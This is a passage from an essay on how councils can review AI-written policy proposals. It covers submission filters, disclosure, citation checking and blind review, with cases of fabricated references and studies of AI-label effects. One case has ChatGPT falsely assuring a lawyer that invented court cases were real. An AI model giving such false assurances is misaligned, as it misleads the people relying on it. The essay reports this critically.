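Suppose the council's staff can review five packages a quarter. Ten used to arrive, of which two were good, so five picked at random would contain one good package on average. Now 200 arrive, of which four are good, so five picked at random would contain 0.1 good packages on average. The council would find a tenth as many good packages as before, even though twice as many arrive.

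Staff wouldn't pick at random, but a quick look may not help them choose much better. The Brennan Center describes a 2020 field experiment in which researchers sent roughly 35,000 emails on policy issues, half of them written by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 state legislators. On three issues the legislators replied equally often to both kinds, and on three others they replied to the machine's emails only 2% less often on average. The experiment tested letters rather than policy packages, but the models have improved greatly since.

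So a council that takes proposals from anyone needs some filter, but the filter need not be origin. To apply an origin rule, reviewers have to recognise machine-written text, and OpenAI withdrew its own detection tool in July 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough. Even a good detector would wrongly accuse many people. If 100 of 1,000 applications are machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 90 machine-written applications and 45 human ones, so a third of the accused wrote their own text. An origin rule also rewards people for hiding their use of AI, because admitting it would deny them a hearing. This is roughly why Rosário kept quiet in Porto Alegre.

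The argument is also weak against the package in the invented city, because the transport department commissioned it, only one package arrived, and the council presumably expected to read it.

A council could limit how many unsolicited proposals each person submits without asking who wrote them, as NIH does with its cap on applications. That cap would stop someone from sending 40 applications even if NIH had no rule about AI, and NIH says relatively few investigators average more than six a year. But NIH knows who its investigators are. If a council allowed each resident two proposals, a company could send a hundred through fifty residents, much as the broadband campaign borrowed people's names.

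Another option is a refundable deposit, which the council would return if the package passed the first checks, whatever it later decided on the merits. People would lose money for submitting careless drafts, whether or not a machine wrote them. But $500 might stop a tenants' association and wouldn't stop a property developer, so the council would need a waiver, which people could use to avoid the deposit.

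A named human sponsor seems the best of the three filters, though none is foolproof. The sponsor signs to say that she has read the package and checked its references, and she answers questions about it in person. Drafting time no longer limits the number of packages, but this requirement would, because each package needs someone willing to answer for it and that person's time is limited. However, people sign things they haven't read, and a sponsor may be unable to explain a clause, as Rosário was. A council could therefore start each review with twenty minutes of questions to the sponsor, and send the package back if she can't say where its main figures came from. It could also limit how many packages one sponsor may have under review at once.

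Institutions also choose part of the burden of reviewing. NIH bars its peer reviewers from using AI for their critiques, so reviewing stays slow while writing gets faster. ACUS recommends software that groups identical comments together. The easiest improvement is probably to do the quick checks first, since a morning of looking up references can save weeks of work on a package that fails those checks.

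### What to disclose, and who answers for mistakes

A line at the bottom of a report saying "AI was used" tells a reviewer almost nothing, because it covers both a spelling check and a package that nobody has read. A useful disclosure has five parts:

- **The system**, including its version, so that a reviewer can look up its record.
- **The prompts.** "Find the best way to reduce congestion" and "make the case for a road charge" would produce very different reports.
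- **The sources** that officials supplied, and whether the system could search for others.
- **The human edits**, above all any change to a number or a condition.
- **The commissioning body**, meaning who asked for the package, who paid, and what they stand to gain from it.

Reviewers who worry that a label will colour their judgement can read the package first and the disclosure afterwards.

It should also state what somebody has checked. Nkosinathi Ndlovu, writing for the South African technology news site TechCentral, reports that a growing number of US federal courts make lawyers certify whether they used AI and confirm that they have independently verified every citation. Confirming the citations is much more useful than disclosing the use of AI. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited six invented court decisions. The lead lawyer had asked ChatGPT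 whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. He could truthfully have said that he had checked, so a certificate has to describe how the citations were verified.

Governments can demand all this in their procurement terms. Deloitte, a consulting firm, used generative AI in a 526-page health-care report for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, and the report contained fake citations. Deloitte corrected them and reissued the report. According to iAfrica, the Canadian government has since changed its request-for-proposals terms to require bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and has reserved the right to assess AI-related risks before or after it awards a contract.

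This is a modest improvement. A bidder can disclose only what it intends to do, and the person who pastes in an unchecked reference eight months later may not have been on the project when the firm wrote its bid, so the client needs a second disclosure when the report arrives. A right to assess risks also achieves nothing unless an official uses it. And as iAfrica describes them, the new terms don't specify who pays when a citation turns out to be false.

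Somebody has to answer for errors because otherwise the person who makes them loses nothing. A false reference takes a second to generate, but a stranger may need an hour to expose it. If the sponsor has to correct it in public, or the firm has to return part of its fee, they have a reason to spend that hour checking it themselves. Reviewers also need someone who can say whether a mistake affects the rest of the package. An AI system can produce an answer, but it can't return a fee or lose its job. Whoever controls the budget and the deadline should be responsible, since a junior official who gets two days to finish a report can't do much about its references.

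### Six references out of 67

In early April 2026, South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment. It proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Safety Institute. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the draft also included an insurance fund for people harmed by AI. The public had until 10 June to respond.

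News24, a South African news site, then reported that the draft cited journal articles that don't exist, and that several of the researchers it credited had never written on the topics cited. Article One, a civil rights group, counted at least six fictitious sources among the 67 in the bibliography. On Sunday 26 April Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft, and it was unclear when a revised version would appear. TechCentral quotes him as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's integrity and credibility. He thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. iAfrica calls this the first time that a government has formally withdrawn an official document over AI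 hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces as if they were true.

It isn't clear that the policy failed because a machine wrote it, since nobody has established how much of the draft came from a chatbot. Khusela Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee on communications, joked that the department should redraft it "without using ChatGPT this time". But a department that doesn't check references can publish false ones from any source. Officials would have found the problem in under six hours if they had looked up all 67 references, at perhaps five minutes each. Ndlovu points out that the department wanted seven institutions to govern AI in the country but had no apparent controls on its own use of it. He doubts that firing somebody would fix that.

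Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a proposal helps explain a made-up citation. Language models produce likely text, such as a real researcher's name followed by a sensible title and a well-known journal, even when no such article exists. A person who invents an article is normally committing fraud, and readers should wonder what else she has lied about. If a model invented it, there may have been no lie, but nobody checked the citation. Either way, readers have a reason to recheck everything else.

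The withdrawal is very weak evidence about whether South Africa needs an AI Ethics Board. A week earlier, the technology investor Stafford Masie had warned in an open letter that the policy might end up "regulating away" the country's part in the AI economy, because it put governance ahead of investment in infrastructure. That objection would apply equally if all 67 of the draft's references were accurate, so the scandal has no bearing on it. Malatsi was still right to stop the consultation, because he was asking the public to spend two months on a text that his own department hadn't checked.

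The remedy is to check the draft and publish it again. Any proposal that relied on one of the fictitious sources would need new support, and the others could stay unchanged.

### A policy that lacked reasons

False references played a smaller part in a US case than the headlines suggested. Since 2010, Congress has funded local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. Three-quarters of the grant money must go to copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, and the rest to testing new ones. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published new grant conditions that required programmes to promote abstinence and teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health. Two counties and two non-profits sued.

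Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven articles HHS cited on body literacy and couldn't find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and the other three resembled articles published in different journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the real articles didn't support HHS's claims either. HHS cited one of them on how adolescents make sexual decisions, but it was about infections among adults with multiple partners.

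On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the policy until the case is decided. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), he calls such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he does not find that AI wrote any part of the notices. Crosscheck's claim that he "found" that HHS built its policy on non-existent citations is too strong. He wrote in a preliminary ruling that the studies "appear" not to exist or not to support the claims, and he discussed them only briefly in the 61-page opinion.

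He ruled mainly on other grounds. HHS had told programmes not to "normalize" sexual activity among minors without explaining what would count as doing so. It had required abstinence-only teaching despite evidence, which the government hadn't rebutted, that such teaching generally doesn't work. It had also dropped its earlier approach without giving reasons. Seven flawless references on body literacy would not have answered most of these objections. Another judge of the same court had already struck down a 2025 notice with some of the same content, because it was vague and HHS hadn't justified it.

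Crosscheck makes the better point that the false references appeared exactly where HHS needed evidence and had hardly any. The law reserved most of the money for methods with proven results, yet HHS itself had acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. The pattern could be deliberate, but it is also what to expect from a language model, which will readily make up a plausible study on a subject that few people have studied. A reviewer should therefore start with the references for the newest and most surprising claims.

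Some of the HHS conditions may have been sensible. Cooper wrote that giving teenagers full and accurate information about contraception "could be a perfectly defensible policy prescription", but that HHS hadn't defended it with any precision. At the hearing, the government's lawyers offered milder readings of several conditions. Cooper replied that these might be sensible too, but that they came from the lawyers, and a court may consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) therefore stops HHS from implementing the entire 2026 policy. It blocks the contraception condition because HHS hadn't argued for it, not because of false references on another subject.

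A judge checks whether an agency has reasoned properly and mustn't do the agency's reasoning for it. But councillors are choosing a policy themselves, so if a good measure comes with a bad argument, they can find a better argument and adopt the measure.

Blocking a policy has drawbacks even when the block is justified. NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported on 25 September that HHS had spent about $500,000 of the $101 million Congress had set aside for the year, with less than a week of the financial year left. The ruling was only one cause. HHS had also cancelled about 50 organisations' grants in June, and Cooper had pointed out that it could reissue the notices under its old guidelines.

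### Correcting the references afterwards

Deloitte's report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations was treated more leniently. In August 2025 the *Australian Financial Review* reported that academics suspected it contained fake references and fabricated quotations. Deloitte confirmed the next month that generative AI tools had introduced errors into the footnotes and reference list. It published a corrected version and refunded part of its fee. The original had passed the firm's own quality checks, according to TechCentral, even though it included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

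This was even more clearly a failure of verification than the South African case. A client hires a consulting firm largely because it expects the firm to know the subject and check its work. If Deloitte's checks had worked and it had disclosed that a chatbot helped draft the report, the department would have had no reason to complain about the chatbot. The refund was fair even if the report's conclusions were right, because the department had paid for checking that Deloitte did badly.

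Whether a corrected version is good enough depends on what the reader can check. If the new references exist and support the conclusions, it doesn't matter that they were added late. But a reader who can't judge them should be wary, because the firm may have kept its conclusions and picked new sources to fit. How long the correction took is a clue. In May 2025 a White House report on children's health turned out to cite studies that don't exist, and officials put out a revised version within hours of calling the errors "formatting issues". That was enough time to replace some references, but hardly enough to reconsider the report's conclusions.

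### Checking the city's package

The claims in the congestion package need sorting by kind before anyone can check them, because a single sentence often contains several kinds. Suppose the supporting report includes this sentence: "The city should use its powers under the road traffic act to charge drivers at peak hours, since the package will remove 4,500 vehicles and drivers ought to pay for the delays they cause."

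The figure of 4,500 vehicles is a factual claim that an engineer can test. Whether the act lets the city charge drivers is a legal question for the city's lawyer, who should also check whether it allows a discount based on income. The claim that drivers ought to pay for delays is a value choice, so no reference can prove it and a false one elsewhere in the report can't refute it. Councillors have to debate it among themselves, assuming they are the right people to settle it.

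Once the claims are separate, the reviewer notes which claims each measure depends on. The case for the bus lanes might depend on bus journey times and the space at the depot, and the case for the rebate on household incomes. A false claim about household incomes then wouldn't weaken the case for the bus lanes. But the rebate has no purpose without the road charge, so rejecting the charge means rejecting the rebate too.

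The reviewer then checks whether each cited source exists, whether the author, title and journal match, and whether the source supports the claim. The last check takes longest and catches mistakes that the others miss. For example, HHS justified its rules on parents' rights by citing a real Supreme Court decision, but the decision was about schools, and many of the programmes run outside schools.

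Looking up whether a source exists is quick enough to do for every reference, and checking only a sample can miss fabrications. A reviewer who looked up ten of the 67 references in South Africa's bibliography at random would have had a 36% chance of missing all six fictitious ones, and with twenty she would have had an 11% chance. If she has to ration her time, she should save it on the slower task of checking whether each source supports the claim it is cited for, starting with the claims on which the whole package depends.

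Then she recomputes the key figures. Removing 4,500 of 40,000 vehicles is a cut of 11.25%, so the package beats its 10% target by only 500 vehicles. If the actual reduction is an eighth smaller than the traffic model's estimate, the package misses the target.

The claim about low-income households needs more work. Suppose that the report gives these yearly figures. A quarter of low-income households drive into the centre at peak hours. Each of those pays $400 in road charges and $60 more for parking, receives a $300 rebate, and saves time worth $80, so it loses $80 overall. Each of the other households gains $40 from faster buses. The average is

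0.25 × (−80) + 0.75 × 40 = +$10

and the claim seems to hold. But that assumes that every eligible driver applies for the rebate. If only 60% do, the average rebate falls to $180, each driving household loses $200 on average, and the overall figure becomes 0.25 × (−200) + 0.75 × 40 = −$20. The claim is true only if about 87% or more of those drivers apply. Nothing in the original sum was wrong, and a reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would have passed it. The council could now ask the transport department to pay the rebate automatically, which would be a better response than rejecting the package.

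Reviewers must also decide how many errors should end the review. Known error rates in the cases so far vary widely. Researchers found that 26 of 492 footnotes (about 5%) were incorrect in a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. South Africa's rate was at least 9%, and HHS's was 71%. A single percentage makes a poor rule because a misprinted year and an invented study each count as one error, even though they mean very different things.

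An invented study matters far more than its share of the bibliography, because it suggests that nobody properly checked the rest of the package. Suppose that someone properly checks half of all packages before submitting them, and that 5% of the checked packages still contain an invented source, against 80% of the unchecked ones. A reviewer who finds an invented source should then be about 94% sure that the package is unchecked. If so, the other references may still be fine, but nobody has verified them or the traffic counts.

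A workable rule would treat errors by kind:

| What the reviewer finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| A wrong year or page number | The sponsor corrects it and the review goes on |
| A real source that doesn't support its claim | The claim goes, along with any measure that depended on it, unless someone finds other support |
| The same problem in more than one reference in ten | The review stops and the package goes back to the sponsor |
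| An invented source, or a real author credited with an article she never wrote | The review stops and the package goes back to the sponsor |

The one-in-ten threshold is a judgement, and a council with little staff time might set it lower. Sending a package back doesn't reject it, because the sponsor can resubmit it once she has rechecked every reference and figure and explained in writing how she did so. If the reviewer then finds another invented source, the council can reasonably refuse to consider the package further until a different sponsor takes it up. The council should announce the rule before any package arrives and apply it equally to packages that people write.

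## Reviewing the text without its label

Suppose the congestion package has passed its first checks: the references exist, the arithmetic works, and the head of the transport department has signed to confirm that she has read it. The council now has to decide how good it is. Several councillors have already announced that they'll vote against anything a machine wrote, and a few enthusiasts will probably be too kind to it because a machine wrote it. Both groups are at risk of a *label effect*, a change in how readers judge the same text when they're told that a different author wrote it.

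A blind review hides the label from reviewers until they have written down their scores. They learn the proposal's origin before the review ends and may then change their minds, but they must record the change. People who think origin matters can therefore still take part.

### How to run one

The council first appoints a clerk who knows where every package came from and scores none of them. The review then goes like this:

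1. The council fixes the criteria and their weights before any reviewer sees a package.
2. The clerk finds at least two rival packages that people wrote for the same problem, such as a consultancy's plan and an older plan of the transport department's.
3. The clerk puts all the packages into the same format, with the same headings and the same length limit, and removes names, logos, endorsements and phrases like "our model".
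4. Each reviewer scores the packages alone, hands in the scores, and guesses which package a machine wrote.
5. The clerk reveals who or what wrote each package, and hands over the disclosures that came with them.
6. Reviewers may change any score. The original stays on the record beside the new one, with the reason for the change.

Without the rival packages, the reviewers would know which package they were reading. The rivals also give them a basis for comparison, since a package with obvious faults may still be the best one available. The councillors in the invented city already know that their transport department commissioned an AI system, and they may have read its plan. They would do better to recruit reviewers from elsewhere, perhaps transport officials in another city, and use the scores when they vote. This kind of review takes weeks of people's time, so it would be excessive for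 a law about stolen water meters.

Fixing the weights first matters more than it may seem. Here are one reviewer's scores out of ten for two of the packages:

| Criterion | Weight | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in peak traffic | 30% | 8 | 6 |
| Effect on low-income households | 25% | 7 | 6 |
| Cost and funding | 25% | 5 | 7 |
| Ease of carrying it out | 20% | 5 | 8 |
| Weighted score | | 6.40 | 6.65 |

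B wins narrowly. With weights of 45%, 25%, 15% and 15%, A would win by 6.85 to 6.45. Both sets of weights are defensible, so councillors who chose between them after learning that a machine wrote A could get whichever result they wanted.

Now the clerk reveals that A is the machine's package and that B comes from a well-known consultancy. The reviewers ask for some changes:

| Change | Reason given | Is it a good reason? |
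|---|---|---|
| A, cut in traffic: 8 to 6 | The system's last three forecasts were too high, and nobody has rerun this one | Yes, until an engineer reruns the model |
| A, low-income households: 7 to 4 | "A computer can't know what it's like to be poor" | No. The reviewer gave the same analysis a 7 an hour ago and hasn't found a mistake in it |
| B, cost: 7 to 5 | The consultancy also sells the parking meters in its plan | Yes, until someone else prices the meters |
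| B, ease of carrying it out: 8 to 9 | The firm is famous | Only if it has carried out plans like this one |

The good reasons concern things a reviewer couldn't have learned from the text, such as a forecasting record or a sales interest, while the bad ones only repeat the label. If the council publishes both sets of scores, anyone can see how much the proposal's origin affected the final result and decide whether the reasons justify that effect.

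One drawback is that a reviewer who has given an 8 may stick to it, even after learning something that ought to change her mind, because people don't like to look inconsistent. The clerk should therefore tell reviewers at the start that the blind score is a first estimate and that some changes are expected.

### Does an AI label change support for a policy?

A council would have little reason to hide a proposal's label from reviewers if labels made no difference to readers. In experiments with the general public, labels have had no detectable effect on support for a policy. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes, and the liability of social media platforms. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each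 read one of the messages. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and the human label was −1.04 points (95% interval −2.89 to 0.80), which could easily be chance. The AI label and no label differed by only 0.11 points.

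These results rule out a large penalty for AI authorship but not a modest one. At the unfavourable end of the interval, the AI label would reduce a message's effect by more than a quarter. Among readers who believed what the researchers told them about the author, the gap was −1.82 points and only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). Among older readers, the gap was −3.13 points, which may matter for a council, since councillors are rarely young. But age was one of five characteristics that Gallegos and colleagues examined, and none of the others made a difference, so I would give that result little weight.

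Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people have firm opinions, and they described the AI as an expert. A councillor who has publicly promised to vote against machine-written proposals is in a very different position from their typical participant, and nobody seems to have run the experiment on people who have made such a commitment.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labelling an article as AI-generated made readers rate it as less accurate but had no clear effect on their support for the policy it described. In mid-2024 they showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For half of the readers, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. Those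 readers rated it 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range, and their interest in the policy was lower by about 3% of the range. Their support for it was only 0.022 points lower, well within chance. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.06 for support, so any effect there is probably small.

People who saw the label trusted the article less but supported its policy just as much. Wang and colleagues suggest that support reflects settled political views, which a single notice won't shift. It is also possible that reading the article didn't change support in the first place, so the label had no persuasive effect to reduce. The experiment can't rule this out, because everyone in it read some version of the article.

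Reviewers in a blind review score accuracy and quality, the measures on which Wang and colleagues found the penalty. A four per cent penalty on a ten-point scale is 0.4 points. That wouldn't change the result of most contests, but package B leads package A by only 0.25 points, so the penalty would put B behind if a machine had written it.

The notice came at the end of the article, so many readers had presumably finished the text before they saw it, but it still lowered their ratings. Reading a proposal before its disclosure therefore only partly protects a reviewer from this effect. She also needs to submit her scores before she sees the disclosure.

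### When a label helps, and when readers choose

Labels also affect which of two texts people prefer. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 846 people recruited online chose between a person's answer and a chatbot's to popular questions from the websites Quora and Stack Overflow, 25 in all. Participants mostly preferred the chatbots' answers, whether or not they could see which answer was which. Seeing the labels made them slightly more likely to choose the human answer. The estimated effect (0.109 in a logistic regression, with a standard error of 0.051) would raise a 40% chance of choosing it to about 43%.

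The participants were paid to take a survey, and the questions weren't about policy, though the researchers call the study a field experiment. The standard error is also unreliable, because the researchers calculated it by grouping participants by gender, a method that needs far more groups than gender provides. For a council, the more useful finding may be that the chatbots' answers were longer, averaging between 1,854 and 2,265 characters, compared with 1,515 for the human ones. That difference could account for some of the preference, so the clerk should set a length limit.

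An AI label can also make people more receptive. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, in which people read arguments against their own views on issues such as vaccination. They were more open to those arguments when they believed an AI had written them, because they saw it as well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade them. In the invented city, a councillor who dislikes road charges might listen more patiently to a machine's case for them than to a rival party's. But if the officials who instructed the machine wanted a road charge all along, his extra patience is a mistake, and hiding the label also protects him from making it.

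### Readers who work on policy

Few of the people in these experiments work in policy. *Man vs. Machine* (Keenan, Koo and colleagues, 2024), a study for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), tested a more relevant group. Its 366 respondents came from eleven countries in Africa and Asia. Four-fifths had at least a master's degree, and about a third described their influence on policy as high or very high. Between October 2023 and March 2024, each read a blog post summarising a research paper about food. Researchers had written some of the posts and GPT-4 the others. The experimenters told some readers that researchers had written the post and others that AI had, regardless of who actually had, so two of the four combinations had a false label.

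The regression results imply that roughly these shares of readers rated the post's overall quality as high or very high:

| | Told that people wrote it | Told that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote it | 70% | 60% |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 54% | 65% |

For this measure, the coefficient is −0.104 (standard error 0.075) for the AI label, −0.164 (0.071) for actual AI authorship, and 0.212 (0.105) for their interaction, which is the extra change when the label and the true author are both AI. For the average of twelve quality ratings, each from 0 to 4, the same coefficients are −0.065 (0.093), −0.198 (0.097) and 0.205 (0.134).

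Keenan and colleagues conclude that readers penalise machine-written posts when they are unsure who wrote them, and that disclosure removes the penalty. The evidence for this is weak. The interaction is significant at the 5% level on only one of the five quality measures, the one in the table. Every post also came with a statement of authorship, so no reader was left unsure who wrote it. To test the effect of ambiguity, the experimenters would have needed a group that saw no label. Readers may instead have reacted to a mismatch between a chatbot's style and a notice crediting a team of researchers, though this is a guess.

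The AI notice also stated that the research team had reviewed the post and took full responsibility for it. So the experiment is better evidence about machine-written text that people vouch for than about machine-written text alone, which makes it a closer match for the city's package than the title suggests.

Keenan and colleagues also describe GPT-4's posts as objectively higher in quality. Their measure was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates from word and sentence length how many years of schooling a reader needs. GPT-4's posts scored 14.6 and the researchers' posts 16.9. The score doesn't depend on whether a post's findings are true. Readers also found GPT-4's posts harder to understand, and neither the label nor the true author had a detectable effect on whether they planned to use or share a post.

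Policymakers seem to have much stronger preferences about who should do a piece of work. Burlacu, in *GenAI*, reports on an experiment in which 813 Italian policymakers chose between ways of producing a research summary. Under the preregistered plan in Bazzoli (2025), *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, each of them would imagine having three months to prepare a policy proposal and then choose eight times between two offers. Each offer would have the summary written by experts, by an AI model, or by an AI model with expert review. The offers also differed in price and speed. An AI summary could cost €250 and arrive the next day, while one from experts could cost €4,000 and take two months.

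The policymakers strongly disliked summaries that AI produced alone, even after allowing for the savings. They preferred AI with expert review to either alternative. They also accepted AI more readily when the researchers described the model as validated, meaning someone had tested its summaries against those of human experts. Burlacu has so far published only an abstract, which doesn't say how large these effects were.

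This is consistent with the weak label effects in the other experiments. Gallegos and colleagues gave people a text to read, whereas the Italian policymakers had to choose before any text existed. People who can't read a text have to judge it by how it will be produced, and asking for validation and expert review is a sensible way to do that. A council might therefore have good reason to refuse to commission an unreviewed machine-written package, but that reason is much weaker once the council has the package and the means to check it.

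### A blind ranking from China

A small study of Chinese social security comes closest to the review described above. Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, took ten papers from a leading Chinese journal and removed the policy recommendations. They gave the rest of each paper to GPT-4o and to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and asked for new recommendations. For each paper, three experts then ranked the original recommendations and the two models' versions, which they saw in random order without knowing who had written which.

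DeepSeek-R1's recommendations came first on nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o's came last on nine. The researchers' recommendations were usually in between. A rule based on whether a machine wrote the recommendations would have either rejected the best set nine times or accepted the worst set nine times.

The comparison wasn't quite fair. The researchers had written in paragraphs and the models in bullet points, so Ke and colleagues converted the researchers' text to bullet points to hide the difference. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models being compared, drafted the conversion. Other experts checked that the meaning had survived, but the bullet points may have left out explanations from the paragraphs. It would be fairer to have an editor with no stake in the comparison rework every entry, and to let each author check the result. The researchers' recommendations had also already appeared in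 print, so the experts judging the entries may have recognised some of them.

In their comments, the experts praised DeepSeek-R1 for systematic plans with specific measures and numerical targets, but found it weaker than the researchers on cost, risk and resistance to change. For delivery riders and couriers, for example, it proposed fines for platforms that evade their duties, set at two to three times the unpaid contributions, and a points scheme linking social security records to school places and public housing. It also assessed the costs as controllable and predicted little social resistance.

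Ke and colleagues set no criteria because they didn't want to miss unanticipated strengths. This makes sense for exploratory research, but if a council did the same, each expert would decide privately how much a missing budget matters. Nobody could tell afterwards whether DeepSeek-R1 won despite its costs or because the experts hardly counted them. Fixed weights would make clear how much costs counted, and a blank box on the scoring form would still let experts note strengths the criteria don't cover.

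Most of these results are dated. GPT-4 wrote the food posts in 2023, GPT-4o wrote the political messages in June 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. Their age matters most for the comparisons of quality, because a 2026 model may write a much better package than any of those. It matters less for label effects, where everyone reads the same text, although readers may have changed since then. Wang and colleagues found that a short introduction to generative AI reduced the accuracy penalty by 0.16 points, so the penalty may have shrunk as people became used to the technology. It could also have grown if they disliked what they saw.

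### Labels on human proposals

People also judge each other's proposals by their source, sometimes much more strongly. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen gave American students with strong political views a made-up newspaper report about a welfare policy. One version of the policy was more generous than any real programme, paying almost $800 a month to a family with one child. The other was harsher than any real programme, paying $250 a month for at most a year and a half. For each version, half of the students read that 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives supported the policy, and the other half read that 95% of Republicans did.

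On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the policy 5.46 with Democratic support and 3.15 without it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without it. Whether the policy was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group. The party label moved ratings by 39% of the scale's range for liberals and 47% for conservatives, compared with about 1% for the AI label in the study by Gallegos and colleagues.

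The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Cohen's analysis included only 72 students, all committed partisans, and the newspaper report quoted politicians as well as giving the party label. A party's support is also evidence about whether a policy fits its voters' values, but it probably doesn't justify ignoring a difference of $550 a month.

The students didn't think they had done this. When asked what had shaped their opinion, they rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 out of 7 and the views of typical Democrats or Republicans at 3.25. The IFPRI respondents similarly rated the authors' reputation as the least important feature of a policy blog. So a council can't ask its reviewers whether a label influenced them and rely on the answer. Telling them to think harder probably won't help much either. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague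 in which clear information about a policy made people rely less on party labels, while encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. That supports hiding the label and giving every package a clear, common format.

A proposal can also lose support because an opponent made it, which psychologists call *reactive devaluation*. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found that Israeli Jews liked a real peace plan by Israeli negotiators less when it was attributed to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each devalued a Palestinian plan when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish "hawks", who favour a hard line, also thought a proposal from their own dovish government was relatively bad for their people, while "doves" did not.

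Judging a proposal by its source isn't always irrational. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are uncertain what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is useful information, because what suits the opponent may well harm their own side. Whether this reasoning applies to a machine's proposal depends on whether someone behind the machine, such as a company that also sells traffic cameras, stands to gain from it.

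If people in the invented city start calling the package "the mayor's AI plan", they may judge it by their opinion of the mayor or of AI. The clerk should therefore hide who sponsored the package as well as the fact that a machine wrote it, along with any reported reactions to it. In an experiment described in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents reaction*, Israeli Jews rated a concession by their own side differently depending on whether the press reported that the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. A line such as "the chamber of commerce welcomes this plan" could have a similar effect on councillors.

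A famous author's name, by contrast, makes reviewers more favorable. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers a real economics manuscript by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known former student of his. The news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous* says that the team invited about 3,300 researchers, and that Smith had more than 54,000 citations at the time and Inoua had 42. When the manuscript named only Smith, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when it named no author and 65% when it named only Inoua. The invitations to these three groups didn't mention an author, so Smith's name can't have caused the gap by attracting kinder reviewers.

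Huber and colleagues conclude that unbiased review requires, at a minimum, hiding authors and reviewers from each other. Nobody knows how good the manuscript was, so their results don't show that 48% was the right rejection rate. But the same pages can't deserve rejection nearly three times as often because of a name, unless the name is evidence of something reviewers can't check. If a famous consultancy's plan gets the benefit that Smith got, the machine's package could lose even if nobody on the council objects to AI.

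### What a blind review misses

Hiding the author also hides who stands to gain, which is the most serious drawback of this kind of review. Suppose one package requires bus-lane cameras to meet a technical standard that only one company's cameras meet. A reviewer who knows that the same company built the AI system will probably examine that clause, but one who doesn't know may miss it. The clerk should look for conflicts of interest before the review begins, including whether any reviewer has worked for one of the authors. Once the authors are revealed, the reviewers should also reread the packages with those interests in mind rather than just adjust a few scores from memory, because they can't adjust for a clause they didn't notice.

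A text's style can reveal who wrote it or affect its scores even without a label. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, gave 285 American adults financial advice with the same facts, numbers and reasoning but in different styles. When the advice had no label, readers rated the style of a professional planner above that of an AI assistant on eight of ten measures. Falsely labeling the AI-style advice as human raised its rating for overall quality by 0.42 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The researchers constructed these styles themselves, and real policy proposals may not resemble them. But the experiment suggests that much of the difference between texts remains after the label is removed.

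Reviewers can prefer one style to another without being able to identify the author. When Gallegos and colleagues gave readers no label, 39% thought a person had written GPT-4o's message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. The clerk therefore asks reviewers to guess which package the machine wrote before revealing the answer. If five reviewers guess at random among three packages, four or more will be right less than 5% of the time. If four or more do guess correctly, the blinding has probably failed, and the council should treat the scores as if the label had been on the cover.

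Blind reviewers can also reward polished writing. Two conference reviewers gave the nonsensical machine-written paper 8 out of 10, and polish helps a human consultancy with a good editor in the same way. As a precaution, the clerk could reduce each package to a single page listing the measures, costs, forecasts and sources, and a second group of reviewers could score only that page. If a package gets 8 on the full text and 5 on the page, either the full text contains an argument that the page leaves out or the prose impressed the first group. If that group can't point to such an argument, the lower score is probably the better guide.

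## Weighing expert agreement against distrust

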